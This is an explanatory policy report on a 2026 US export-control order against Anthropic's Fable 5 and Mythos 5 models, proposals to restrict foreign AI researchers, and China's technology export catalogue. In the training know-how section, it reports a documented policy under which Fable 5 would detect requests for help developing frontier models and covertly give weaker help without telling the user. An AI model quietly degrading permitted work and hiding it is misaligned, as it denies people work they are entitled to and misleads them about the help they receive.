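The two sides settled the matter without agreeing on how serious it had been. Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which of these changes had persuaded officials.

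### The two legal grounds

BIS had no enforceable Commerce Control List entry for AI models because it had abandoned the one for model weights in 2025. It therefore based the letter on two powers that do not depend on the list.

One was section 4817(b)(1) of the U.S. Code, part of ECRA's section 1758 on emerging technologies. It lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on a technology essential to national security, including by writing to a single company. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

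The other was section 744.22(b) of the EAR. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will be diverted to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. This power covers any item subject to the EAR, even one that would normally be EAR99.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often used is-informed letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually sales to named customers, but it calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

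### Why lawyers called the order novel

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two new claims in the letter. The department treated an AI model itself as subject to export controls, whereas the Diffusion Rule had covered only a model's weights. It also treated letting someone use the model over the internet as an export.

The first claim is hard to fit into the EAR's definition of technology, which is information needed to develop, produce or use an item. The letter did not name an item for which anyone needed Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The definition mentions "models" as a form of technology, but Mayer Brown traces that word to at least 1996, long before companies sold access to language models.

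The second claim conflicts with BIS's advice. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that a company does not export software by letting foreign customers run it remotely, as long as the company transfers no technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions for years, and the opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026.

Congress also seemed to think BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. It was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. The bill is useful evidence against the order but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency already has.

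Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* tests the claim against the wording of the rules. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, but a Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

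Lawyers also questioned the order's scope. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but the letter required a licence for every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using the section this broadly.

The order also had a procedural problem, because Section 1758 requires the government to invite public comment as part of identifying an emerging technology. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether the department had followed the required process before it acted. The department could perhaps cite its 2018 notice, but there it only asked how to identify such technologies and did not identify any.

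### The case for the order

Rozenshtein, a law professor who criticised how the government acted, still thought the legal framework was plausible on its face. Congress wrote section 1758 for technologies that develop faster than the control list can be updated, and it specifically allowed interim controls on a single company. That power would be of little use in an emergency if the department first had to spend a year writing a rule.

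The security concern also had some basis. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence.

A foreign intelligence service that wants to break into a power company needs only the model's answers, not a copy of the model. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, makes the related point that a model's capabilities can become available worldwide even if its weights never leave the United States. If export controls are meant to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries, it may seem arbitrary for them to cover weights that nobody outside the company receives but not the service that people use.

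Rozenshtein suggests a way to fit this concern into the existing rules. The EAR apply to some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If a model's answer contains information necessary to develop such a tool, the answer might be controlled technology, and the company certainly releases it to the user. This theory could justify blocking dangerous answers. It would justify blocking all use by foreigners only if the filters failed so often that the company could not keep dangerous answers from reaching users, and the two sides disagreed about whether the filters failed that often.

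The department could also argue that access amounts to release because it lets a rival copy the model's abilities through distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing. The Harvard essay finds this argument weak because the rules exclude object code even though people can reverse-engineer it. The comparison is imperfect, since distillation at scale may be easier than recovering good source code, but BIS would still have to explain why one user's handful of prompts should count as a release.

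One argument for the worldwide scope is that a Chinese agency that could not open an account in Beijing might use a front company in Singapore or a contractor in London. BIS had made a similar argument for requiring licences for model weights in every country. But a blanket ban on access is harder to justify than a blanket control on weights, because a company can close a suspicious account but cannot undo a leak of weights.

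The most damaging practical objection is that other models could do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable 5 do. If a Chinese agency could get the same help from a Chinese model, taking Fable 5 away from foreigners protected very little. The objection is weaker for Mythos 5, whose full abilities were not available elsewhere, but only vetted organisations had access to it.

Critics also asked why the government had singled out Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Some observers suspected retaliation. The quick settlement suggests officials wanted changes to Fable 5, though it does not rule out other motives.

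### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

Anthropic also cut off Americans in the United States, which the order did not require, because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A typical account shows an email address, a payment card and a rough location, none of which proves citizenship. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States.

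Business customers made the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that companies build models into coding tools, sales platforms and automated agents, which send requests on behalf of many people. Anthropic might know that a request came from a bank in Ohio without knowing whether an American or an Indian employee had typed it. To comply, the bank would have needed to check its staff and route their requests accordingly.

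Even a very accurate check for foreign users would have left a large legal risk. If a model had 100 million users, half of them foreign, and the check wrongly admitted one foreign user in a thousand, 50,000 unlicensed users would have access. If BIS treated each as one violation, the flat administrative fine of $374,474 would total about $18.7 billion. BIS can fine a company even for an honest mistake.

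The shutdown therefore affected many people whom the government did not want to restrict. Nextgov reports that they included users at the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency that had been working with Mythos 5. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during this period to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the order.

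Anthropic knew who its foreign employees were, which was not true of its foreign customers. The letter barred these employees from Mythos 5 for two weeks and from Fable 5 for 18 days. Neither of Anthropic's statements describes how its teams reorganised their work, but the ban would have complicated it. For example, a British engineer on a work visa could have helped write the new filter for Fable 5 but could not have sent prompts to the model to test it, while a British colleague with a green card could have. The letter did not mention individual answers from the model, so it was also unclear whether the colleague could show the test results to the engineer on the visa.

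Rozenshtein warned that a control on Anthropic's staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The second letter partly solved this by exempting foreign staff for Mythos 5, but it came two weeks late and did not help with work on Fable 5, the model with the disputed safeguards.

### The Legion lawsuit

The only known court challenge came from Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada that used Fable 5 to build and run its legal software. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company claimed a contractual right to the model and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA. The company also argued that the model's output was protected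 "informational material", like a book or a film.

Legion's case would have been difficult, because ECRA exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary court review. It would probably have had to show that the order fell outside the statute. The remote-access argument suited that approach, because if using a model is not an export, ECRA gives the department no power to require a licence for it.

Legion dropped the suit before the court decided it, after the department lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. One of Legion's lawyers said there that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". No court has ruled for the department or barred it from sending another such letter.

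### After the withdrawal

Lutnick withdrew the June order without replacing it with a general rule on AI models. Mayer Brown had suggested that BIS could use its temporary holding category, which once contained software for analysing satellite images, to publish a technical threshold for all developers. Other labs could then at least have known whether their models were covered.

The government has relied partly on informal requests. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and said it did not want such reviews to become permanent. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary such cooperation is when a developer that declines might receive an export order. BIS does not publish is-informed letters, so outsiders may not know if it sends one to another lab.

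The rule BIS issued in November 2026 does address remote access, but only to chips. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule's restriction on data centres serving companies from China and other embargoed countries applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip capacity. That is roughly the capacity of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Taking on such customers after the chips arrive is a change of use that can also require a licence.

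This design avoids two weaknesses of the June order. First, BIS controls the chips, which are plainly items under the EAR, so it does not have to claim that using them remotely is an export. Second, a data centre has to find out where its corporate customers are headquartered, which is much easier than checking every user's nationality. The rule has its own legal problems, and Morrison Foerster considers some of its claims about existing data centres contestable.

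### What the order implies for training know-how

While the June letter was in force, a foreign researcher at Anthropic could not use Fable 5, even to correct an email. The letter did not stop the researcher from learning how Anthropic had trained Fable 5, because it named only the models, and unpublished training methods were still EAR99.

The legal argument would have been simpler the other way round. The table below compares four things the department might try to control.

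| What BIS might control | Who receives it | Would sharing it be a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Staff who work with the files directly | Probably |
| Answers from a model | Every user | Yes, but BIS would have to show that an answer is controlled technology |
| Use of a running model | Every user | Doubtful, because the user sees no weights or code |
| Training know-how | Researchers at the lab, and anyone they tell | Yes, once a colleague explains it or shows it to them |

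A lab that explains an unpublished training recipe to a foreign engineer is clearly releasing technology. Section 744.22(b) applies to any item subject to the EAR, so BIS could require a licence for the recipe without listing it first, provided it found an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. A letter that required one lab to get a licence before showing a particular recipe to Chinese nationals would therefore have a stronger legal basis than the letter Anthropic received. The main legal uncertainty would be free speech, since no court in the encryption cases decided whether the government may require a licence for a private technical conversation inside a company.

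Such a letter would also avoid the problem that caused the shutdown. A lab has a few thousand employees and already holds their immigration papers, so it can tell who is a foreign person.

Complying would be harder in other ways. A company cannot withdraw a training method from people who have already learned it, so a letter would stop only later disclosures. The lab would have to keep some researchers, including some who had helped invent the methods, out of meetings, code repositories and internal documents. It could not cut everyone off, as Anthropic was able to do with the models within hours, because that would stop its own research.

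People can also acquire know-how by using a model. Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Fable 5 that the model would detect requests for help developing frontier language models and give less effective help without telling the user. The day before the export order, Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that the company had agreed to make these limits visible after researchers protested. If a model can give good advice on training other models, each answer might transfer some of the knowledge that a foreign engineer would otherwise get from a colleague. Under Rozenshtein's theory, such an answer could count as technology. It would normally be EAR99, so the company would need no licence to provide it unless BIS sent another letter.

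## Proposals to limit foreign researchers' access at American AI labs

BIS has never added AI training methods to its control list, so an American lab can normally share them with any foreign researcher it employs. In 2026 some officials considered barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether. The administration has not announced such a ban, and in June it offered to help labs vet their staff instead.

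### The idea of a ban and the offer of vetting

The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*, summarised by Just Security, reported that officials had floated the ban before the executive order of 2 June 2026. Companies objected, and the order left the ban out. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the order contained the voluntary scheme for examining new models, cybersecurity measures, and tougher enforcement against AI-enabled cyberattacks.

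The published accounts do not make clear whether green-card holders would have counted as foreign, or whether the ban would have covered training code and documents as well as models.

On 5 June President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which is mostly about how military and intelligence agencies use AI. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) includes "assisting with personnel vetting" among the kinds of help the agencies may offer, but it does not mention employees' nationality, and no lab has to accept the help.

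A lab in a dispute over limits on government use of its technology might not want the Pentagon to hold files on its researchers. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the same memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly impose such limits.

A week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department's letter briefly barred Anthropic's foreign staff from two models. Since then the government has dealt with access mostly in private. On 1 July, Reuters relayed a report that planned voluntary standards would clarify who could use new models in the United States and abroad. The leading companies agreed to a framework in August, but Fortune (2026) reports that the administration does not plan to publish it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has terms on foreign staff. In a letter that Fortune quotes, five Democratic senators complained about the government's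 "unpredictable approach" to frontier models and said they worried that customers would move to Chinese models.

Congress has paid more attention to government laboratories than to private AI labs. IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee introduced the GATE Act to limit access to the national laboratories by people from adversary countries. They cited more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in fiscal 2025. The government already decides who enters those laboratories, whereas a similar rule for OpenAI or Google would have to regulate private employment.

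Two House hearings in mid-2026 addressed spying on AI companies. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) describes one where some witnesses warned about decades of Chinese technology theft and others cautioned against broad anti-China measures. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covers the other, where former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace.

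### The arrest at OpenAI

In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no indication that the engineer had improperly taken model weights, source code or customer data. The device could still have captured know-how, since people discuss unpublished methods in meetings.

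*An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the engineer, a Saudi citizen, had a green card and had lived in the United States for more than a decade. The deemed-export rule does not count green card holders as foreign persons, so a ban that used the rule's definition would not have applied to the engineer.

The arrest of a Saudi OpenAI employee revived calls for tech companies to focus on hiring American citizens. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) attributes this argument to Palmer Luckey of the weapons maker Anduril and the venture capitalist Shaun Maguire. In April, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team had argued for a faster route to citizenship for foreign hires.

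The Pentagon had already raised the issue in its dispute with Anthropic, when its chief technology officer wrote in court papers in March that the department's concerns included the company's reliance on staff with ties to China. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record behind the government's blacklisting of Anthropic as "slim", though it is referring to the record as a whole.

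### How many researchers a ban would affect

Labs do not publish their employees' nationalities. Mulligan said that a significant number of OpenAI's staff were not American citizens, and that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to Just Security. A ban would affect at most this share, and probably a much smaller one, because the estimate includes naturalised citizens, green-card holders and Americans who studied abroad.

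MacroPolo, a former think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, used a different method for its Global AI Talent Tracker. It looked at researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and treated the country of their first degree as their country of origin. For the 2019 edition, it drew 175 papers at random and traced their 675 authors. In the 2022 edition, 38% of the top researchers at American institutions had a first degree from China, up from 27% in 2019, and 37% had one from the United States, up from 31%.

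Just Security gives the 38% as the share of all authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences. That is hard to reconcile with MacroPolo's worldwide figure of 47% for 2022, and Just Security may have confused the two groups.

Conference authors are also an imperfect guide to lab staff, because many work at universities and because labs that keep their methods secret publish less. A first degree from Beijing also does not show whether someone now has a green card. Annual limits for each country mean that Chinese and Indian applicants often wait years longer for a green card than Europeans do, so a rule based on immigration status would affect them for longer.

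### The argument for using nationality

Supporters of restrictions can argue that foreign researchers may be coerced, without assuming that they are disloyal. Cotton and Lee point to China's National Intelligence Law, which requires citizens to support state intelligence work. Someone with parents in China may also be easier to threaten. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned of job applicants with false identities and of pressure on staff after they join. Hiring checks can miss pressure that begins later.

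Nationality is a poor measure of a researcher's vulnerability to foreign intelligence services. A naturalised American whose parents live in Shanghai may be under more pressure than a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in California. An intelligence service can also pay or blackmail someone born in Ohio. A ban on foreign researchers would not restrict either of these Americans, and it would exclude many people who pose little risk.

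### How a technology control plan would work in an AI lab

Chip makers and defence companies have long managed foreign employees' access through technology control plans. BIS looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security argues that frontier labs should adopt such plans in place of a ban. Combined with Upadhyay's advice to employers, its proposal would run roughly as follows:

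1. The lab classifies its software, source code and technical information, and works out which items need a licence for which nationalities.
2. It sorts jobs by how much harm their access could do.
3. It screens each employee to a depth that matches the job.
4. It logs what employees ask its internal models and what the models answer.
5. It applies for licences in the cases that remain.
6. It trains staff in the rules and checks regularly that the plan works.

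Just Security proposes three levels of screening for the third step.

| Access | Screening |
|---|---|
| Most jobs | Immigration status and government lists of restricted people |
| Questioning unreleased models, or testing whether they can help with weapons or cyberattacks | A review of the person's contacts with countries of concern |
| Moving raw model weights, or switching off a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire on matters such as foreign influence and finances, followed by continuous checks |

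The review at the middle level borrows from section 126.18 of the ITAR, under which nationality alone does not bar someone from arms technology. Like the EAR's rule for foreign employers, section 126.18 lets a company screen for "substantive contacts" instead, which include continuing contact with a country's agents or citizens. A lab that applied this test literally would flag almost every Chinese researcher who calls home. A workable version would have to distinguish family calls from ties such as a salary from a Chinese state programme.

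Even good screening would flag mostly innocent people, because spies are rare. Suppose a lab has 1,000 foreign researchers and two are spies. If screening flags 80% of the spies and 5% of everyone else, it will on average catch 1.6 spies and flag about 50 innocent researchers, so about 97% of the people flagged would be innocent. A lab could reasonably respond to a flag by investigating further or narrowing the researcher's access, but a flag would rarely justify dismissal.

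The tiers also suit model weights better than training know-how. Few people need to move the weights, so the top tier can stay small, but hundreds may need parts of the training recipe to do their jobs. A lab can split the recipe so that the people who choose the data do not see the reinforcement-learning methods. This limits what any one person can take, whatever their nationality, though teams that cannot share what they learn may repeat one another's mistakes.

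Some labs already restrict access and screen staff. Constantin reports that OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and that Anthropic uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risks. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building that houses its most advanced AI team. CTech cites an earlier report that Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening of new and existing staff.

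### When a model's answer is itself controlled

A lab may need a control plan even if BIS never lists training methods or models, because a model's answers can contain controlled technology, as Rozenshtein suggested in the Fable 5 dispute. For example, if a lab asks a foreign engineer to test whether an unreleased model can help design a missile part, letting the engineer see the answer may be a deemed export.

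Whether it is one depends on the answer. An answer that repeats a public textbook would not qualify. An answer that combines public facts into a working method nobody has published is harder to classify. BIS has no general test for this, and the engineer may not know enough about missiles to recognise the problem.

Just Security proposes that labs log prompts and answers. An ordinary access log records who opened a file, but a model can generate controlled information that was never in a file. Prompt and answer logs would deter misuse, help the lab find violations and support a voluntary report to the government. They would also accumulate sensitive material, so the lab would have to restrict who could read them. They would not capture conversations between colleagues, who could share a training recipe in person.

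Some answers may fall under the ITAR rather than the EAR, and the lab cannot always predict which. The difference matters most for Chinese citizens, because BIS may grant them a licence for controlled civilian technology, while the State Department has a policy of refusing them licences for arms technology. The maximum civil fine is also higher under the ITAR, at more than $1.2 million per violation. Upadhyay cites Boeing's $51 million settlement over violations that included unauthorised transfers of technical data to foreign persons.

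Just Security concludes that labs may have to exclude Chinese citizens from tests designed to draw out weapons information, but not from frontier models in general. A nationality rule seems reasonable for these tests, since it would affect few jobs and the information is clearly dangerous. The rule would not protect training methods, which are EAR99.

### What employment law allows

A lab that followed the advice to hire only citizens would probably break the law. The Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids employers to reject citizens, refugees and recent green-card holders because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Workers on temporary visas have less protection under that act, but civil rights law forbids discrimination by national origin, with a limited national security exception.

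Export rules do not justify a general preference for citizens, because they treat green-card holders and refugees as US persons. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export-compliance checks had discriminated against non-citizens. A government ban on foreign staff would give labs a legal defense they lack today, although employees could still challenge the ban itself.

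California law also complicates vetting. If an employer there uses an outside firm to investigate someone's background, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires the employer to disclose the nature of the inquiry, get written consent and offer the person a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because an employer should not show a candidate a counterintelligence assessment.

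The government could help under NSPM-11 by keeping the sensitive evidence and sending the lab only a recommendation about access, which might avoid the problem. Just Security also suggests that Congress could override the California requirements for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs. Either solution would make mistakes harder to correct, because a researcher who lost access might never learn why.

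### Evidence from the China Initiative

The best evidence on how scientists react to this kind of suspicion comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. Its stated targets were trade-secret theft and economic espionage, but prosecutors also charged academics with failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions, and several of those cases failed.

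Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, and published the results in *PNAS* in 2023. Of these scientists, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to respond, and many who had thought about leaving may not leave.

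The same researchers also used the addresses in scientists' publications to track their moves, and counted 19,955 scientists of Chinese descent who began their careers in the United States and left between 2010 and 2021. Annual departures rose by about 75% after the initiative began, and by 2021 two-thirds of those leaving went to China. The initiative probably caused only part of the rise, because departures were already growing before 2018, Chinese universities were improving, and the pandemic disrupted the last two years of the period.

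In a 2024 working paper, Robert Flynn and colleagues made a more careful comparison, using CVs and publications to study how the careers of ethnically Chinese and other scientists changed as American–Chinese tensions grew. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. Many went to other English-speaking countries. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists already in the United States fell by 2–6%. These estimates cover the tensions in general, not only the prosecutions.

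The studies suggest that suspicion deters newcomers more than it drives out established researchers. A 2025 study by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, is consistent with this for AI. It followed 100 top Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did. High pay and access to computing power may have kept them there.

A ban on using frontier models could affect AI labs more than the China Initiative affected universities, because it would keep researchers from doing much of their job. The initiative frightened many scientists but left most of them free to do their research. A ban would not, however, threaten anyone with prison. Exempting existing staff, as BIS did for most workers when it listed quantum technology in 2024, would reduce departures but still discourage new applicants.

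The departure of foreign researchers matters for security as well as for research. If a ban pushed an experienced researcher to a lab in Beijing, it could cause the transfer of know-how it was meant to prevent. China restricts travel by some of its own AI engineers and appears to regard their departure as a risk in itself.

The case for limiting foreign researchers' access is strongest for model weights and weapons-related tests, because few people need access to them and excluding researchers would disrupt little of a lab's work. It is weaker for training recipes, where exclusion would cause far more disruption.

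## China's technology export list in use: TikTok's algorithm and the Manus sale

China added one kind of AI know-how, the technology behind personalised recommendations, to its main technology export list in August 2020, more than four years before BIS listed model weights. The listing helped turn the forced sale of TikTok's American business into a deal in which the Chinese owner kept the algorithm and licensed it out. When Meta bought Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, Chinese officials used a different set of rules to undo the purchase.

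### How the catalogue works

The Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export (the Chinese catalogue) dates from 2001. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs it with the science ministry. Its legal basis is the Foreign Trade Law, which allows export restrictions for many reasons besides national security. Geopolitechs' *Strengthening Legal Toolkit for International Economic Confrontation*, a newsletter article on the law's latest revision, lists these reasons. They include establishing or speeding up a particular domestic industry and, since 1 March 2026, a catch-all for any other circumstances that require a restriction. MOFCOM can therefore openly protect a commercial lead, whereas American officials using ECRA must normally cite national security or foreign policy.

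*Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by the Georgetown research centre CSET, lists 23 prohibited entries and 109 restricted ones. Exporters need a licence for restricted technologies and may not export prohibited ones at all. Prohibited technologies include satellite encryption and the making of traditional Xuan paper. Recommendation technology comes under a restricted entry, 086501X. The 08 stands for the year the entry joined the list (2008), 65 for the software industry, 01 for the entry's place within that industry, and X for "restricted".

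The State Council's *Administrative Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Technology Import* (2020) defines an export as a transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. The definition covers selling or licensing a patent, transferring technical secrets, providing technical services and "transfer of technology by other means". A Beijing company may therefore need a licence to advise a foreign customer or to transfer technology to its own Singapore subsidiary. The definition does not clearly cover an engineer who leaves China to take a job abroad.

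The original 2001 text of these regulations, which the UN's intellectual property agency WIPO publishes in English, sets out the licence procedure:

1. The exporter applies to MOFCOM, which consults the science ministry and decides within 30 working days.
2. If MOFCOM approves, it issues a letter of intent. Only then may the exporter begin "substantive negotiation" with the foreign party.
3. The exporter signs a contract and submits it with a list of the technical information involved. MOFCOM has another 15 working days to decide.
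4. The contract takes effect on the day MOFCOM issues the licence.

The American system has no equivalent of the second step, which gives officials a say before the parties have agreed on anything.

Under the revised Foreign Trade Law, a violator who gained more than 500,000 yuan (about $74,000) can be fined one to five times the gain. For smaller gains, or none, the maximum fine is 500,000 yuan. Serious cases can lead to prosecution. Because the fine depends on the gain, it could be very large when know-how is exported as part of a billion-dollar sale.

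### The separate list for dual-use items

China controls technology with military uses under a different law, the Export Control Law of 2020. CSET's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026) translates the rules that implement this law for dual-use items. The rules took effect in December 2024 and cover goods and services as well as technology. MOFCOM also runs this system, but with a separate list and separate licences. It can impose temporary controls on unlisted items for up to two years and extend them twice.

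The two systems also define exports differently. The dual-use rules apply whenever a Chinese citizen or organisation provides a listed item to a foreign person, as well as to transfers out of the country. If a Beijing lab explained a listed dual-use technology to a Canadian employee in its own office, the rules could apply, much as the American deemed-export rule would. The same conversation about a technology in the catalogue would not obviously be an export, because the technology would not have left China.

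### The August 2020 entries and the first attempt to sell TikTok

TikTok, a video app owned by the Beijing company ByteDance, depends on an algorithm that predicts which videos each user will want to watch. On 6 August 2020 President Trump, citing national security, ordered a ban on dealings with ByteDance, to take effect in 45 days. On 14 August he ordered the company to sell TikTok's American business within 90 days. Microsoft and Oracle were already competing to buy it.

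China revised the catalogue on 28 August 2020. This was the first revision since 2008 and affected 53 items, according to an analysis by the lawyers Jing, Li and colleagues. Two of the new restrictions cover "data analysis-based personalized information push service technology" and "artificial intelligence (AI) interactive interface technology", in CSET's translation of the current text. In 2020 the second entry applied to such interfaces in general, with speech recognition as an example. By December 2023 MOFCOM had narrowed it to interfaces made specially for Chinese and for China's minority languages.

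The current recommendation entry includes methods for learning a user's preferences, modelling the features of content and matching the two, as well as continuous training on "massive data". It therefore covers know-how about training AI, but only for one kind of system. MOFCOM listed what the technology does instead of defining a training method, so a company cannot escape the entry by switching to a different algorithm. As written, however, the entry also covers the recommendation engine of an ordinary online shop.

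The revision's timing suggested that TikTok was a target, although the government did not say so. The day after the revision appeared, the state news agency Xinhua published an interview with Cui Fan, a trade professor, who advised ByteDance to study the new list and consider whether to suspend its negotiations. ByteDance promised to comply. A licence could take 45 working days (about nine weeks), plus the time to negotiate a contract, so ByteDance could hardly have obtained one before the American ban was due to start.

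The revision removed nine items from the list and added 23. Chinese state media presented it as routine. Beijing Review's *Relaxing control over technology exports* argued that China had loosened some controls and that such lists originated in the West.

ByteDance rejected Microsoft's bid in September and proposed a partnership with Oracle and Walmart in which it would keep the algorithm. That deal was never completed. American courts blocked the ban, and President Biden withdrew it in 2021. The entries on China's export list had made a full sale harder, but the first attempt ended mostly because of events in the United States.

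### A licence in place of a sale

In April 2024, Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok from January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. The law also ruled out continued cooperation with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm. MOFCOM had said in 2023 that a sale would involve a technology export and need its approval. ByteDance told an American court that the Chinese government would not allow it to sell the recommendation engine. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement while the two governments negotiated.

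The United States and China announced a framework in September 2025, after talks in Madrid. Wang Jingtao, a senior Chinese internet regulator, said it included licensing the algorithm and other intellectual property. Chinese officials also said they would review the technology exports involved under Chinese law. China's technology regulations treat a licence as an export, so Beijing had control over the licensing arrangement as well as over a sale.

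When the deal closed on 22 January 2026, a new joint venture took over the American app's data security, content moderation and recommendation algorithm. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each own 15% of the venture, and ByteDance owns 19.9%. ByteDance still owns the original algorithm and licenses it to the venture, which retrains it on American users' data and keeps it in Oracle's American cloud. ByteDance's own TikTok companies still run advertising and online shopping.

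Retraining gives the joint venture its own model weights, but the design and method come from ByteDance. The venture's engineers presumably need some of ByteDance's code and know-how to retrain the model, so Beijing probably allowed some of the listed technology to leave China. Outsiders cannot tell how much, because the companies have not published the licence. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected in 2025 that a shared algorithm would break the American law.

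In the TikTok case, the catalogue worked mainly as a bargaining tool. It gave ByteDance a legal reason to refuse a full sale and Beijing a formal veto. The veto was credible because ByteDance has its headquarters, many of its engineers and much of its business in China.

### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus had much less left in China when Meta bought it. According to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), the company behind it, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In mid-2025 it moved its base to Singapore and laid off staff in China. Its product, launched in March 2025, is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. The agent relied largely on other companies' language models, so the company's know-how was more in getting models to complete long tasks than in training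 a frontier model.

Meta bought Manus in late December 2025 for about $2 billion. *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026) reports that Meta promised Manus would have no remaining Chinese ownership and would end its services in China. Most of Manus's employees were already in Singapore.

On 8 January 2026 a MOFCOM spokesman said the ministry would work with other departments to examine Meta's purchase of Manus. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* gives the full statement, which named the rules on export controls, technology exports and outbound investment. The Financial Times reported that officials were considering whether Manus had needed an export licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore. Cui Fan, who in 2020 had advised ByteDance to reconsider its talks, had called for such an investigation. Geopolitechs thought China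 might not penalise Manus in the end, because the company seemed to have left the country completely.

In March the Financial Times reported that China had barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country during the review. The government had not announced any such restriction.

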